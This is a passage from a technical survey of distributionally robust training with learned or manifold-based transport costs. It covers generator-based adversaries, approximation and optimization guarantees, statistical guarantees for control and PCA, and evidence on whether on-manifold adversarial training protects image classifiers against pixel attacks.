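The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines whether the adversary can add new inputs. KL-DRO limits KL(P ‖ P₀), which confines the adversary to the data. With the order reversed, KL(P₀ ‖ P_φ) is infinite only if the generator stops producing something in the data, so the adversary can add new inputs as long as it keeps producing the existing ones.

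Wen and Yang regard this as a way to keep the adversary's distributions consistent with the data, but the divergence does not measure how unrealistic the new inputs are. If a generator reproduces the data 90% of the time and produces something else entirely the other 10%, the divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, whether that 10% consists of plausible images or static. An autoencoder's reconstruction loss does not measure this either, because it depends only on what the decoder does with the codes of training inputs. The bound is also vacuous if the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, since H(P₀) is then minus infinity and C is infinite. In practice, the outputs probably stay realistic because the adversary starts from a well-trained generator and changes it only a little.

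The adversary makes those changes with a reinforcement learning method. It draws samples from the generator, makes those with a high classifier loss more likely, and limits how far their probabilities can change in one update. A multiplier, like λ, rises when the reconstruction loss exceeds ε and falls otherwise. Wen and Yang let the adversary adjust only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps. The trainer then draws a new data set from the altered generator and updates the classifier or predictor on it.

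No term in this procedure penalizes moving one input to another, so ε can't be interpreted as a distance. Wen and Yang set ε to 0.015 for a diffusion model of electricity data and to 65 for an autoencoder of digits.

### Electricity and handwritten digits

In the main experiment, Wen and Yang predicted the carbon intensity of electricity. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other combinations of region and year, from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Two of the competing methods also used generators. DRAGEN limits the Wasserstein distance between distributions of codes, so it does assign a transport cost to each move. P-DRO uses a generator to represent the adversary in KL-DRO. The table gives mean squared errors.

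| Training | Average | Worst of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary, with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Altered autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 |
| Altered diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The altered generators did best by a wide margin, but adding samples from an unaltered diffusion model to ordinary training achieved 62% of the average improvement and beat both KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO. Much of the benefit therefore came from more realistic data, and the rest came from the adversary. The 2025 paper reports the same figures for the diffusion model, so it is not independent evidence.

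Halving the width of the diffusion model's network raised the average error by 9% and the worst error by 19%. Wen and Yang also added three kinds of noise to the test sequences, and the diffusion version kept the lowest average error with each. Smooth random noise even reduced its error on Queensland in 2024 from 0.0450 to 0.0355. Other methods improved there as well, so noisier data were not always harder to predict.

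In the second experiment, a network with eight hidden units learned from 4,096 MNIST digits. It was tested on other MNIST digits and on USPS digits (images from the US postal service), with and without added noise. Averaged over the eight test sets, accuracy was 71.5% for the altered autoencoder, 68.3% for DRAGEN with the same type of autoencoder, and 62.0% for ordinary training. On clean USPS digits, the altered autoencoder scored 71.8%, 6 points above the next best method. On clean MNIST digits, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (85.3% against 85.6%), and on MNIST images with a part blank, it scored 3 points below DRAGEN.

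The digit experiment had no run that trained normally on the autoencoder's output. Its data-augmentation baseline added plain Gaussian noise instead. In the electricity test, the run with generated data accounted for most of the gain. Without a similar run on the digits, the 71.5% could be due as much to the generator as to the adversary.

### Unseen regions, rare classes and generator errors

Observed inputs cannot cover a high-dimensional manifold densely. Placing an input within about 0.1 of every point in a unit cube takes around 1,000 inputs in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Blanchet and Kang show how this affects the adversary's budget in linear regression when the number of unlabelled inputs grows in proportion to n, the number of labelled examples. The appropriate budget shrinks like 1/n in one or two dimensions but only like 1/n^0.64 in ten, because the adversary has to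 move examples further to reach a useful destination. GDRO has no access to unlabelled inputs, so it gives no weight to any region without a training example.

When label changes have infinite cost, each class, including rare ones, keeps its original share of the probability. If a class makes up 1% of the labelled examples, the semi-supervised adversary can make those examples harder but cannot increase their share. It also cannot use a class with no labelled examples. GDRO can increase a class's share, but only through links to other classes in the graph. If the rare examples are disconnected from the rest of the graph, their total weight never changes, however badly the classifier does on them.

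A generator can produce more of a rare class. Raising the class's share from 1% to 10%, while shrinking the other classes in proportion, gives a divergence of about 0.07. But a limit that allows this divergence would also let the adversary send 7% of its samples to places where no data occur, and it will do so if the loss there is higher. If the original generator renders the rare class badly, the additional samples will be bad too. Wen and Yang did not test generators on rare classes.

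The error caused by what a generator cannot express can be bounded. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the generator can produce a distribution within Wasserstein distance Γ of the worst one that could arise in use. If ε is large enough to allow that distribution, the adversary underestimates the worst loss by at most LΓ, plus any error from an imperfect search. For example, if L = 7 and Γ = 0.1, LΓ is 0.7. In practice, nobody knows Γ because it depends on distributions that have not yet occurred.

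A generator can also connect parts of the data that should be separate. If a decoder is continuous and its codes fill a connected region, its outputs also form a connected set. Suppose the circle had a second gap at π, so that the positive and negative examples formed two separate arcs. A decoder that covered both arcs would also have to produce inputs somewhere between them, where there are no data. An adversary using the pullback metric could then cross from one class to the other at a finite transport cost, although no path along the true data connects them.

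## Computation and statistical guarantees with a learned cost

For each example, an adversary who can move inputs anywhere must find the point that maximizes the loss minus λ times the transport cost. If the search stops short of the maximum, the model is trained against a weaker adversary than the one in the theory. A learned cost can make this search harder, and it complicates any guarantee about future data when the same examples determine the centre, shape and size of the uncertainty set.

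### Replacing the maximum with an average

Blanchet and colleagues needed an algorithm for losses and costs that have no closed form. They replaced the maximum over all points u with the soft maximum

ε log ∫ exp( [ℓ_θ(u, y) − λ c(x, u)] / ε ) f(u) du,

where f is a probability density and ε is a small positive number. The exponential gives most of the weight to points near the best one, and the smaller ε is, the more it does so. The trainer can estimate the gradient by drawing points from f, weighting each by its exponential, and averaging the loss gradients there.

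The soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum, and for small enough ε it falls short by at most dε log(1/ε), where d is the number of input variables. The earlier example of a single training input at 1 shows how small ε has to be. With a loss of 7u, squared distance and λ = 17.5, the true maximum is 7.7. The table uses a standard normal density for f.

| ε | Soft maximum | Shortfall | dε log(1/ε) |
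|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.28 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 7.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 7.65 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 7.69 | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |

The bound holds here only once ε is somewhere below 0.01. The published algorithm sets ε to 0.5 and never lowers it.

More input variables make the approximation worse. An exact adversary doesn't change added coordinates that don't affect the loss. The softened adversary spreads its probability around the best point in every coordinate, with a variance of about ε/(2λ), and this spread adds to the transport cost. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, with ε = 0.001 and a budget of 0.04, the optimal λ rises from 17.5 to about 45. Random displacement then uses about 85% of the budget, and the useful move shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08.

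A smaller ε fixes this but makes sampling harder, because only samples very close to the best point then count. Blanchet and colleagues draw their samples from a normal distribution centred at zero in the ambient space. In four dimensions, about 9% of standard normal samples fall within a distance of 1 of the centre. The share drops to one in 5,800 in ten dimensions and about one in 7 × 10¹⁶ in 30 dimensions. The 2017 data sets had between 4 and 56 variables, so sampling was already difficult for the larger ones. For images, nearly every sample would be noise, and the weighted average would depend on the few least bad samples. The same problem appears in the proof, where the error term includes the logarithm of the lowest value of f near the maximum.

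Blanchet and Kang's adversary can move probability only to a finite list of inputs, so its soft maximum is a sum over that list and can be computed without sampling.

### How large the penalty has to be

Gradient ascent needs no samples, but it finds the best point reliably only if the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The second derivative of the loss is then at most L in every direction, while that of λ‖u − x‖² is 2λ. If λ > L/2, their difference curves downward everywhere, so it is strongly concave and has one maximum. (Sinha and colleagues give the threshold as L because they start from a cost whose second derivative is at least 1, and that of squared distance is 2.)

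With a Mahalanobis cost, the second derivative of the penalty along a unit vector v is 2λvᵀΛv. Its lowest value is 2λ times the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, so the problem is easy if

λ × (smallest eigenvalue of Λ) > L/2.

The cheapest direction therefore sets the threshold.

| Cost matrix | Smallest eigenvalue | Penalty that guarantees a single peak |
|---|---|---|
| I (ordinary distance) | 1 | λ > L/2 |
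| diag(4, 0.25) | 0.25 | λ > 2L |
| SAL, with its smallest weight fixed at 1 | 1 | λ > L/2 |
| I + τbbᵀ (earlier model) | 1 | λ > L/2 |
| I + 99xxᵀ (normal steps cost 100 times as much) | 1 | λ > L/2 |
| I − P (sensitive changes free) | 0 | none |
| A rank-one fit to labelled pairs | 0 | none |

Raising the cost of some directions doesn't make the optimization problem harder. Lowering the cost of a direction makes the problem hard sooner as the penalty shrinks, and if a direction has zero cost, no penalty, however large, can remove the peaks in the loss along it.

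The eigenvalue condition is sufficient but not always necessary, because the loss may not curve much along the direction with the lowest transport cost. The logistic loss of a linear classifier curves only along β, and the exact threshold is βᵀΛ⁻¹β/8. For β = (1, 1), this is 0.25 with ordinary distance (Λ = I) and 0.53 with Λ = diag(4, 0.25). The eigenvalue condition would require 1 in the second case.

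The guarantee also limits how far the adversary can move. At twice the threshold, the adversary's best point is at most a Euclidean distance of ‖g‖/L from the example, where g is the loss gradient at the example. If ‖g‖ = 1 and L = 100, the limit is 0.01. The limit is the same for every Λ, so learning the cost doesn't raise it.

L is hard to compute for a real network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that upper bounds on even a simpler quantity, how fast a network's output can change, reach the order of a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A penalty large enough to guarantee a single peak would therefore barely let the adversary change the data. Useful penalties are much smaller, so the adversary's search has many peaks.

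### Wasted transport and two remedies

The best adversary then cannot be found, but its moves must satisfy a condition that is easy to check. Reshuffling destinations among examples with the same label leaves the total loss unchanged, so if the adversary is the best possible, no such reshuffling can lower the total transport cost. Moves with this property are called cyclically monotone. The Monge gap is the average transport cost that the best reshuffling would save, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an adversary's penalised loss is below the best possible value by at least λ times this gap.

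On a line, gradient ascent from each example always passes the test if its steps are small enough, but in the plane it can fail. The researchers give a case where λ is 3 and the loss has two long, narrow hills, one higher than the other. Ascent takes an example at (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill and one at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher hill. The table compares three ways of assigning these destinations.

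| Assignment | Average squared distance | Average loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each example keeps its own destination | 18.3 | 259 |
| The examples swap destinations | 14.0 | 272 |
| Both take the destination on the higher hill | 21.7 | 403 |

The swap removes the wasted transport but gains only 13. Sending both examples to the higher peak gains 145. Most of the shortfall came from the first example stopping at the wrong peak, which also caused the wasted transport.

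Multi-start particle ascent uses this observation. It pools the current destinations of all examples in a batch, assigns each example the destination with the highest loss minus penalty for that example, and continues gradient ascent from there. It repeats this for several rounds and ends with another reassignment. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for any λ > 0, the result approaches the best possible one as the batch grows. Their proof assumes that the data have positive density everywhere, which is false for data on a lower-dimensional manifold.

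Their other remedy is to train a network to move the inputs. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient where the function has a kink). They therefore use an input-convex neural network, whose output ψ(x) is convex in x by construction, and move each input x to ∇ψ(x).

The swapping argument does not apply to examples from different classes. If the decision boundary is at 0, a good adversary pushes a negative example from −0.1 to 0.1 and a positive one from 0.1 to −0.1. Swapping their destinations would reduce the transport cost to zero, but neither example would then be misclassified. The gradient of a convex function on a line never decreases, so a single convex network whose only input is the example could not produce both moves. It would need the label as an additional input, or each class would need its own network.

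The researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Two of the competing methods, Sinkhorn DRO and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO, sample from a softened worst-case distribution, much as Blanchet and colleagues do. Accuracy is in per cent. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted | Monge gap | Time (s) |
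|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | 81.92 | – | – |
| Fixed radius | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Ascent from each example | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 79.41 | 0.00137 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 81.10 | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
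| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

Both remedies beat every other robust method on every measure of accuracy. The convex network was 9 points more accurate under AutoAttack than ascent from each example, but took three times as long. Its accuracy was only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on weak attacks.

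The wasted transport is probably too small to explain the gains. If the Monge gap is in the same units as the attack radius, ascent from each example wasted about 0.3% of the squared radius. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO had seven times that gap and was still more accurate under both attacks. Better starting points could instead explain the result for multi-start ascent. The comparison with the unconstrained network shows that the convex network's constraint helps, but it may help by keeping the map smooth.

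The results are modest in absolute terms. The leading classifier in Bai and colleagues' test reached 75.78% against fixed-radius attacks of the same nominal size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not try to match such systems, and they suggest adding their adversaries to existing training methods. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later collections of similar photographs, ordinary training was still the most accurate, at 87.1% and 83.1%, compared with 82.6% and 80.1% for the convex network.

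### Changing variables

These experiments used ordinary distance, but the results carry over to any fixed Mahalanobis cost with a positive definite Λ. Such a cost equals ordinary squared distance after the linear map z = Λ^½x, where Λ^½ is the symmetric square root of Λ. The trainer can transform the data, run either remedy with ordinary distance, and transform the moved points back, though the last step is impossible if Λ has a zero eigenvalue. In the original coordinates, the best adversary moves x to Λ⁻¹∇φ(x) for some convex function φ. The change of variables also explains the eigenvalue rule. It scales each eigenvector direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so a small eigenvalue compresses the loss along its direction and makes it curve more sharply.

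A geodesic cost is harder to handle because no change of variables can flatten a sphere, or most other curved manifolds, without distorting distances. On the circle with a gap, we can use the angle as the variable, which turns geodesic distance into ordinary distance on a line. Ascent from each example is then already cyclically monotone.

The swapping argument works for any cost, so multi-start ascent could use a geodesic cost if the trainer could compute the distance from every example to every candidate destination and take ascent steps that stay on the manifold. The convex network would need more extensive changes, with geodesics replacing straight moves and a related, cost-dependent condition replacing convexity. Huang and Ding's method moves each example separately and does not do this.

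### Learning the shape and the size from one sample

The usual first step toward a statistical guarantee is to make the budget large enough that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with high probability, say 95%. Whenever the set contains it, every classifier's worst-case loss over the set is at least as high as its true expected loss.

This reasoning depends on the trainer fixing the cost before seeing the data. If each of 20 candidate costs gives a set that misses the true distribution 5% of the time, and the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one set misses it. A trainer who picks the cost with the lowest worst-case loss will tend to pick one whose set misses the true distribution, because such a set can make the loss look too low. Learning the cost from one part of the data and building the set around the rest avoids the problem, but with the 20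 to 150 examples of the 2017 experiments, it leaves few for each step. Cross-validation, which those experiments used, can work well but gives no guarantee of this kind.

Sinha and colleagues offer a different guarantee, a certificate that bounds the loss on every distribution within a budget ρ of the true one. The bound is the average penalised loss on the training data, plus λρ and an allowance for sampling error. The allowance has to cover every cost the trainer might have learned. The certificate also depends on finding the true maximum for each training example. In the example with two hills, ascent reached an average of 259 when at least 403 was possible, so a certificate based on 259 would have been far too low.

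### An uncertainty set for control

Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, prove a guarantee that still holds when the cost is learned from the same data. Their controller steers a system whose next state depends linearly on its current state, the control input and a random disturbance. The adversary chooses the distribution of the disturbances.

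The learning has two levels. The inner level computes the robust controller for a given Λ by solving a problem that is convex here because the costs and constraints are piecewise linear. The outer level simulates this controller from many starting states and adjusts Λ to lower the system's average running cost while limiting how badly the system violates its safety constraints.

The guarantee starts with ordinary distance. If the disturbances rarely take extreme values, the set of radius r ≤ 1 around N samples contains the true distribution with probability at least

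1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max(m, 2)),

where m is the dimension of the disturbances and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Let σ be the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Λ. (Wu and colleagues define their matrix as the square root of Λ here, so σ is its largest eigenvalue.) Distance under Λ is at most σ times ordinary distance. Therefore, whenever the ordinary set of radius r contains the true distribution, so does the set with cost matrix Λ and radius σr. This holds for every Λ at once, which is why the trainer may choose Λ after seeing the data.

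By the same inequality, the learned set always contains the whole ordinary set, which is a drawback of the guarantee. With Λ = diag(4, 0.25) and r = 0.2, σ is 2 and the new radius is 0.4. The adversary can then shift all the data by 0.2 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second, compared with 0.2 along either axis before. Learning can therefore extend the adversary's reach in some directions but can't reduce it in any. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as less conservative, which can be true of their performance, but at equal r their uncertainty sets are never smaller.

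In the main test, the system had two state variables, and the researchers built the set from 10 sampled disturbance sequences of five steps each. The second test was an inventory problem with uncertain demand. The table gives the average cost of running each system.

| Controller | Linear system | Constraint violations | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 862.8 | 8% | 808.48 |
| Λ learned from one starting state | 84.87 | 7.8% | 549.75 |
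| Λ learned from a range of starting states | 46.24 | 7.8% | 397.90 |

The learned cost reduced the running cost of the linear system by 95% (the paper's text gives 90.2%, which doesn't match its table) and that of the inventory system by 51%. Violations stayed below the permitted 10%. But the learned sets may also have been larger, and the comparison includes only one ordinary-distance controller. Testing ordinary-distance controllers with a range of radii would show how much of the improvement came from the shape of the learned sets.

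The theorem guarantees little for such a small sample. The disturbance sequences have 2 × 5 = 10 dimensions, so halving r while keeping the same probability takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many samples.

### Principal component analysis, where only the shape matters

Blanchet and colleagues (2017) describe choosing a budget just large enough that some distribution in the set would make the true parameters optimal. This is less demanding than requiring the set to contain the true distribution. In linear regression, this budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

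Xu, Wood and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry*, extend the idea to a learned cost. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a few directions that describe the data well. It minimises the reconstruction error, the average squared length of the part of each example that those directions miss. With ordinary squared distance and radius r, the worst-case reconstruction error is

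(√(reconstruction error on the data) + r)²

for every choice of directions. Since the adversary adds the same r to every candidate, robust PCA picks the same directions as ordinary PCA, whatever the budget.

A cost matrix Λ multiplies r by √ρ, where ρ is large if the directions that PCA discards include one with a low transport cost. When PCA discards more than one direction, the resulting formula is an upper bound, which Xu and colleagues minimise. Suppose the data have variance 1 along the first of two axes and 0.9 along the second, we keep one axis, and r = 0.2. The table gives the square root of the worst-case error.

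| Axis kept | Ordinary distance | Λ = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.149 | 1.149 |
| Second | 1.200 | 1.100 |

Ordinary PCA keeps the first axis because it has more variance. Under the second cost matrix, robust PCA keeps the second axis, because leaving it out would let low-cost perturbations along that axis increase the reconstruction error. Robust PCA therefore favours directions tangent to the data manifold if the cost is low along the manifold and high away from it.

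Xu and colleagues estimate a diagonal Λ after first running ordinary PCA. The residual version gives a low cost to variables with a lot of variation that PCA missed, and the PCA-block version to variables with a lot of variation that PCA captured. They then find the smallest change to the data, measured with the estimated cost, that would make the true directions satisfy PCA's optimality condition. As the sample size n grows, n times the squared size of this change converges in distribution to a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, and the quantiles of that sum determine the budget.

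Estimating Λ from the same data doesn't change this limit as long as Λ converges to a fixed positive definite matrix, so the proof doesn't cover a rank-one fit. It also assumes a fixed number of variables and gives no guarantee for small samples, unlike the theorem of Wu and colleagues. The resulting radius shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as ordinary sampling error in PCA. The learned cost therefore keeps shifting the estimate by an amount comparable to that error, in a direction that depends on Λ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this shift improves the estimate.

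The simulations used 100 training examples with 20 variables, kept three directions, and increased the variance of certain directions in the test data. The table shows the reduction in test error compared with ordinary PCA.

| Do the leading training components contain the directions that shift? | Shift | Residual cost | PCA-block cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | None | −2.7% | −0.8% |
| Hardly | Strong | 9.6% | 2.9% |
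| Partly | None | 0.1% | −2.7% |
| Partly | Strong | −0.7% | 11.8% |

Which cost works better depends on where the important directions are, and a trainer usually doesn't know this. When 5% of the training examples contained large errors at right angles to the true directions, the PCA-block cost reduced the error by 8.8% and the residual cost by 0.9%. At 15%, the reductions were 0.9% and 8.5%, respectively. In another design, with identical training and test distributions, the PCA-block cost reduced the error by 2.7% and brought the estimated directions much closer to the true ones.

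Each example in the real data was a region of a photograph, described by 19 measurements. Xu and colleagues trained on one type of region and tested on another. With 200 training examples, the residual cost reduced the error by 30% when they trained on foliage and tested on path, and by 19% when they trained on window and tested on brickface. They chose these two of the 42 possible ordered pairs because they expected ordinary PCA to miss the relevant variation.

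### Ordinary distance already adapts to the manifold

Guarantees that require the set to contain the true distribution weaken in high dimensions. If the data fill a d-dimensional space, the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of n examples and the distribution it came from shrinks like n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10 images, halving this distance would take 2^3072 times as many examples, a number with 925 digits. A geodesic cost measures distance only within a low-dimensional manifold, but this may not solve the problem.

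But Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the dimension of the data rather than the dimension of the space around them. For data on a smooth, bounded m-dimensional manifold, the p-Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of n examples and the true distribution shrinks at roughly n^(−1/m) when m > 2p. On a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the distance takes about 1,024 times as many examples, even if each example has 3,072 coordinates. The result holds for ordinary Euclidean distance, and the trainer doesn't need to know the manifold.

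Their theorem covers any compact metric space, so it also applies to geodesic distance on such a manifold. The convergence rate is the same as for straight-line distance because the two distances nearly coincide at short range. A geodesic is never shorter than a straight line, so the transport distance between a sample and the distribution it came from is never smaller under the geodesic cost. It can be much larger where parts of the manifold are close in space but far apart along the manifold. For example, if a sample from the circle with a gap has too many examples at one edge of the gap and too few at the other, ordinary transport can correct this by moving probability a distance of 0.2 across the gap, while geodesic transport has to shift probability all the way round the circle. Convergence speed is therefore not a reason to prefer a geodesic cost.

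Real data lie at best near a manifold, so their dimension depends on the scale. A thin band around a curve looks one-dimensional until there are enough examples to reveal its width. Weed and Bach show that this can make convergence much faster for small samples than in the long run. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) finds the same behaviour and extends the upper bounds to unbounded spaces.

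A manifold cost can improve the contents of the uncertainty set. Suppose the data lie on a flat manifold and a normal step has 100 times the squared cost of a tangential one. The sample and the distribution it came from then differ only along the manifold, where the cost is ordinary distance, so the radius r used with that distance is still enough. At that radius, the adversary can move the data by r along the manifold but only by r/10 in the normal direction. Wu and colleagues' rule instead multiplies the radius by 10, which lets the adversary move the data by 10r along the manifold and by r in the normal direction.

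That smaller set is safe only if the trainer has estimated the manifold accurately. If the estimate is off by 0.01 in the normal direction, the budget needed to reach the true distribution rises by 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. If moves off the estimated manifold have infinite cost, any such error leaves the true distribution outside the uncertainty set, however large the budget.

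## Whether training near the manifold protects against attacks away from it

A transport cost limits only the adversary used in training. A real attacker can change any pixel slightly, and nearly all such changes move the image off the data manifold. If these changes had a high transport cost during training, the worst-case distributions contained few of them, so there is no obvious reason to expect the classifier to resist them.

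Many users don't face an attacker, so they may not need protection far from the manifold. A hospital may only worry that next year's patients will differ from this year's, and those patients will still produce realistic data. In that case, moving training inputs far from the manifold may waste the adversary's perturbation budget. This argument is weaker for small departures from the manifold, because ordinary measurement noise moves inputs in every direction.

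### A weight that tangential moves never test

Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, with a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). A linear classifier gives each point the score x₁ + 50x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. It classifies both examples correctly, but moving the positive example down by 0.03 changes its score from 1 to −0.5 and flips the prediction. A horizontal move would have to be longer than 1 to flip it. Even random vertical Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would cause the classifier to misclassify the positive example 2.3% of the time.

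Training against an adversary that moves only along the line does not correct this. Every input it produces has x₂ = 0, so w₂ has no effect on the loss and keeps its starting value. The same is true if the adversary can choose only observed inputs, or only the outputs of a generator that reproduces the line.

If the squared cost of normal moves is finite, at k times that of tangential ones, the penalty on the weights is proportional to √(w₁² + w₂²/k). Since w₂ does not help to fit the data, its best value is zero for every finite k. In this idealised case, even a very high finite cost solves the problem, but an infinite cost does not, because it removes w₂ from the penalty.

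Real data usually vary a little in the thin directions, and this variation can predict the label. Suppose the two examples are instead at (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), and the trainer wants the linear boundary that maximizes the minimum transport cost of causing a mistake. If m = (1, 0.01), the distance to the boundary, as measured by the transport cost, is wᵀm/√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w), which is largest when w is proportional to Λm, or (1, 0.01k).

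| Squared cost of a normal step, relative to a tangential one | Best weights, up to scale | Shortest Euclidean move that causes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.01) | 1.00 |
| 100 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | (1, 10) | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | (1, 100) | 0.02 |
| Infinite | (0, 1) | 0.01 |

A high normal cost can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable. The adversary used in training makes the horizontal coordinate unreliable, so the classifier learns to rely on the vertical one, which a real attacker can change easily. SAL deliberately uses the same mechanism to shift a classifier from unstable covariates to stable ones.

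### Many directions off the manifold

An image has many normal directions, and an attacker can use all of them at once, so a small weight on each can still allow a short attack. If the data line has m normal directions, each with a weight of 0.1, the shortest move that flips the example at 1 has length 1/√(1 + 0.01m). This length is 0.995 for one normal direction, 0.71 for 100 and 0.10 for 10,000.

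Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this number, the codimension, is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. They drew 1,000 points from each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and placed the circles in spaces with more and more dimensions. Ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack as dimensions were added, even though the data stayed the same.

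They also measured the angle between each one-step attack and the normal directions. The last column below gives the result that random directions would produce, as a baseline for their measurements.

| Normal directions | Attacks within 10° of them | Random directions within 10° (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks point off the manifold much more often than chance when there are few normal directions. With 500 normal directions, almost any direction is nearly normal, so we can no longer learn anything about the network from the angle. The angle still matters for defence, because an attacker with no knowledge of the manifold will produce perturbations that leave it.

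Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found the same pattern in images. They generated one data set, FONTS, by transforming letters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew the true manifold and could search for the point on it nearest to each attacked image. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result. But random noise on a 784-pixel image would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional space.

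Their theoretical argument is more informative. A well-trained network has almost the same low loss at every point of the manifold near a given example. Where the loss is constant along the manifold, it has no tangential slope, so any gradient is normal to the manifold. An adversary restricted to tangent directions can therefore barely increase the loss, however steeply it rises in other directions.

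### Robust on the manifold, fragile off it

Stutz and colleagues measured the two kinds of robustness separately by attacking the same networks in two ways. The ordinary attack changed an image's pixels, while the on-manifold attack changed the image's code in a generator. Each class had its own generator so that the true label would stay the same. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in networks trained on such attacks. With fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% regardless of test error.

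Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. On-manifold adversarial examples are realistic inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so training on them should reduce ordinary test error. It did, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST than on FONTS and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the generators reproduced less well. Training on adversarially chosen rotations, shears and similar transformations restored the benefit. Changing the strength of the on-manifold adversary did not affect resistance to ordinary attacks.

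Even the benefit for generalisation depended on keeping the classes apart. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, on-manifold training slightly increased test error on both FONTS and EMNIST. They had reduced the largest permitted change to the code from 0.3 to 0.1, but too many images still crossed into another class while keeping their old label. A geodesic cost carries the same risk where classes touch on a shared manifold.

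*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that these early experiments used synthetic data and small image collections. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues moved to photographs. They trained a generator on ten broad classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the generator's closest reproduction. Every image in the new data set therefore lay exactly on a known manifold.

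They then trained image classifiers against a pixel adversary, an on-manifold adversary, or both. The pixel adversary could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold adversary could change each entry of the generator's code by up to 0.02. The fog, snow and Euclidean attacks in the table were not used in training. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack | Fog | Snow | Euclidean attack |
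|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.70 |
| On-manifold adversary | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 | 28.38 | 5.92 |
| Pixel adversary | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 | 46.39 | 41.98 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 | 51.19 | 51.36 |

On-manifold training raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 points and made on-manifold attacks much harder, but a pixel attack still defeated the classifier on almost every image. This is the most direct evidence for the objection that training near the manifold does not protect against attacks away from it. Training against pixel attacks, in turn, left the classifier vulnerable to on-manifold attacks. Training against both kinds of attack kept nearly all of both the pixel robustness and the accuracy gain on unaltered images.

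On the original photographs, which were not exactly on the generator's manifold, the classifier was 67.21% accurate after ordinary training and 71.08% accurate after training against pixel attacks. Training against a single-step on-manifold adversary produced the most accurate classifier, at 79.15%. That classifier is the best choice if nobody will attack the system, but its accuracy under the pixel attack was only 0.19%.

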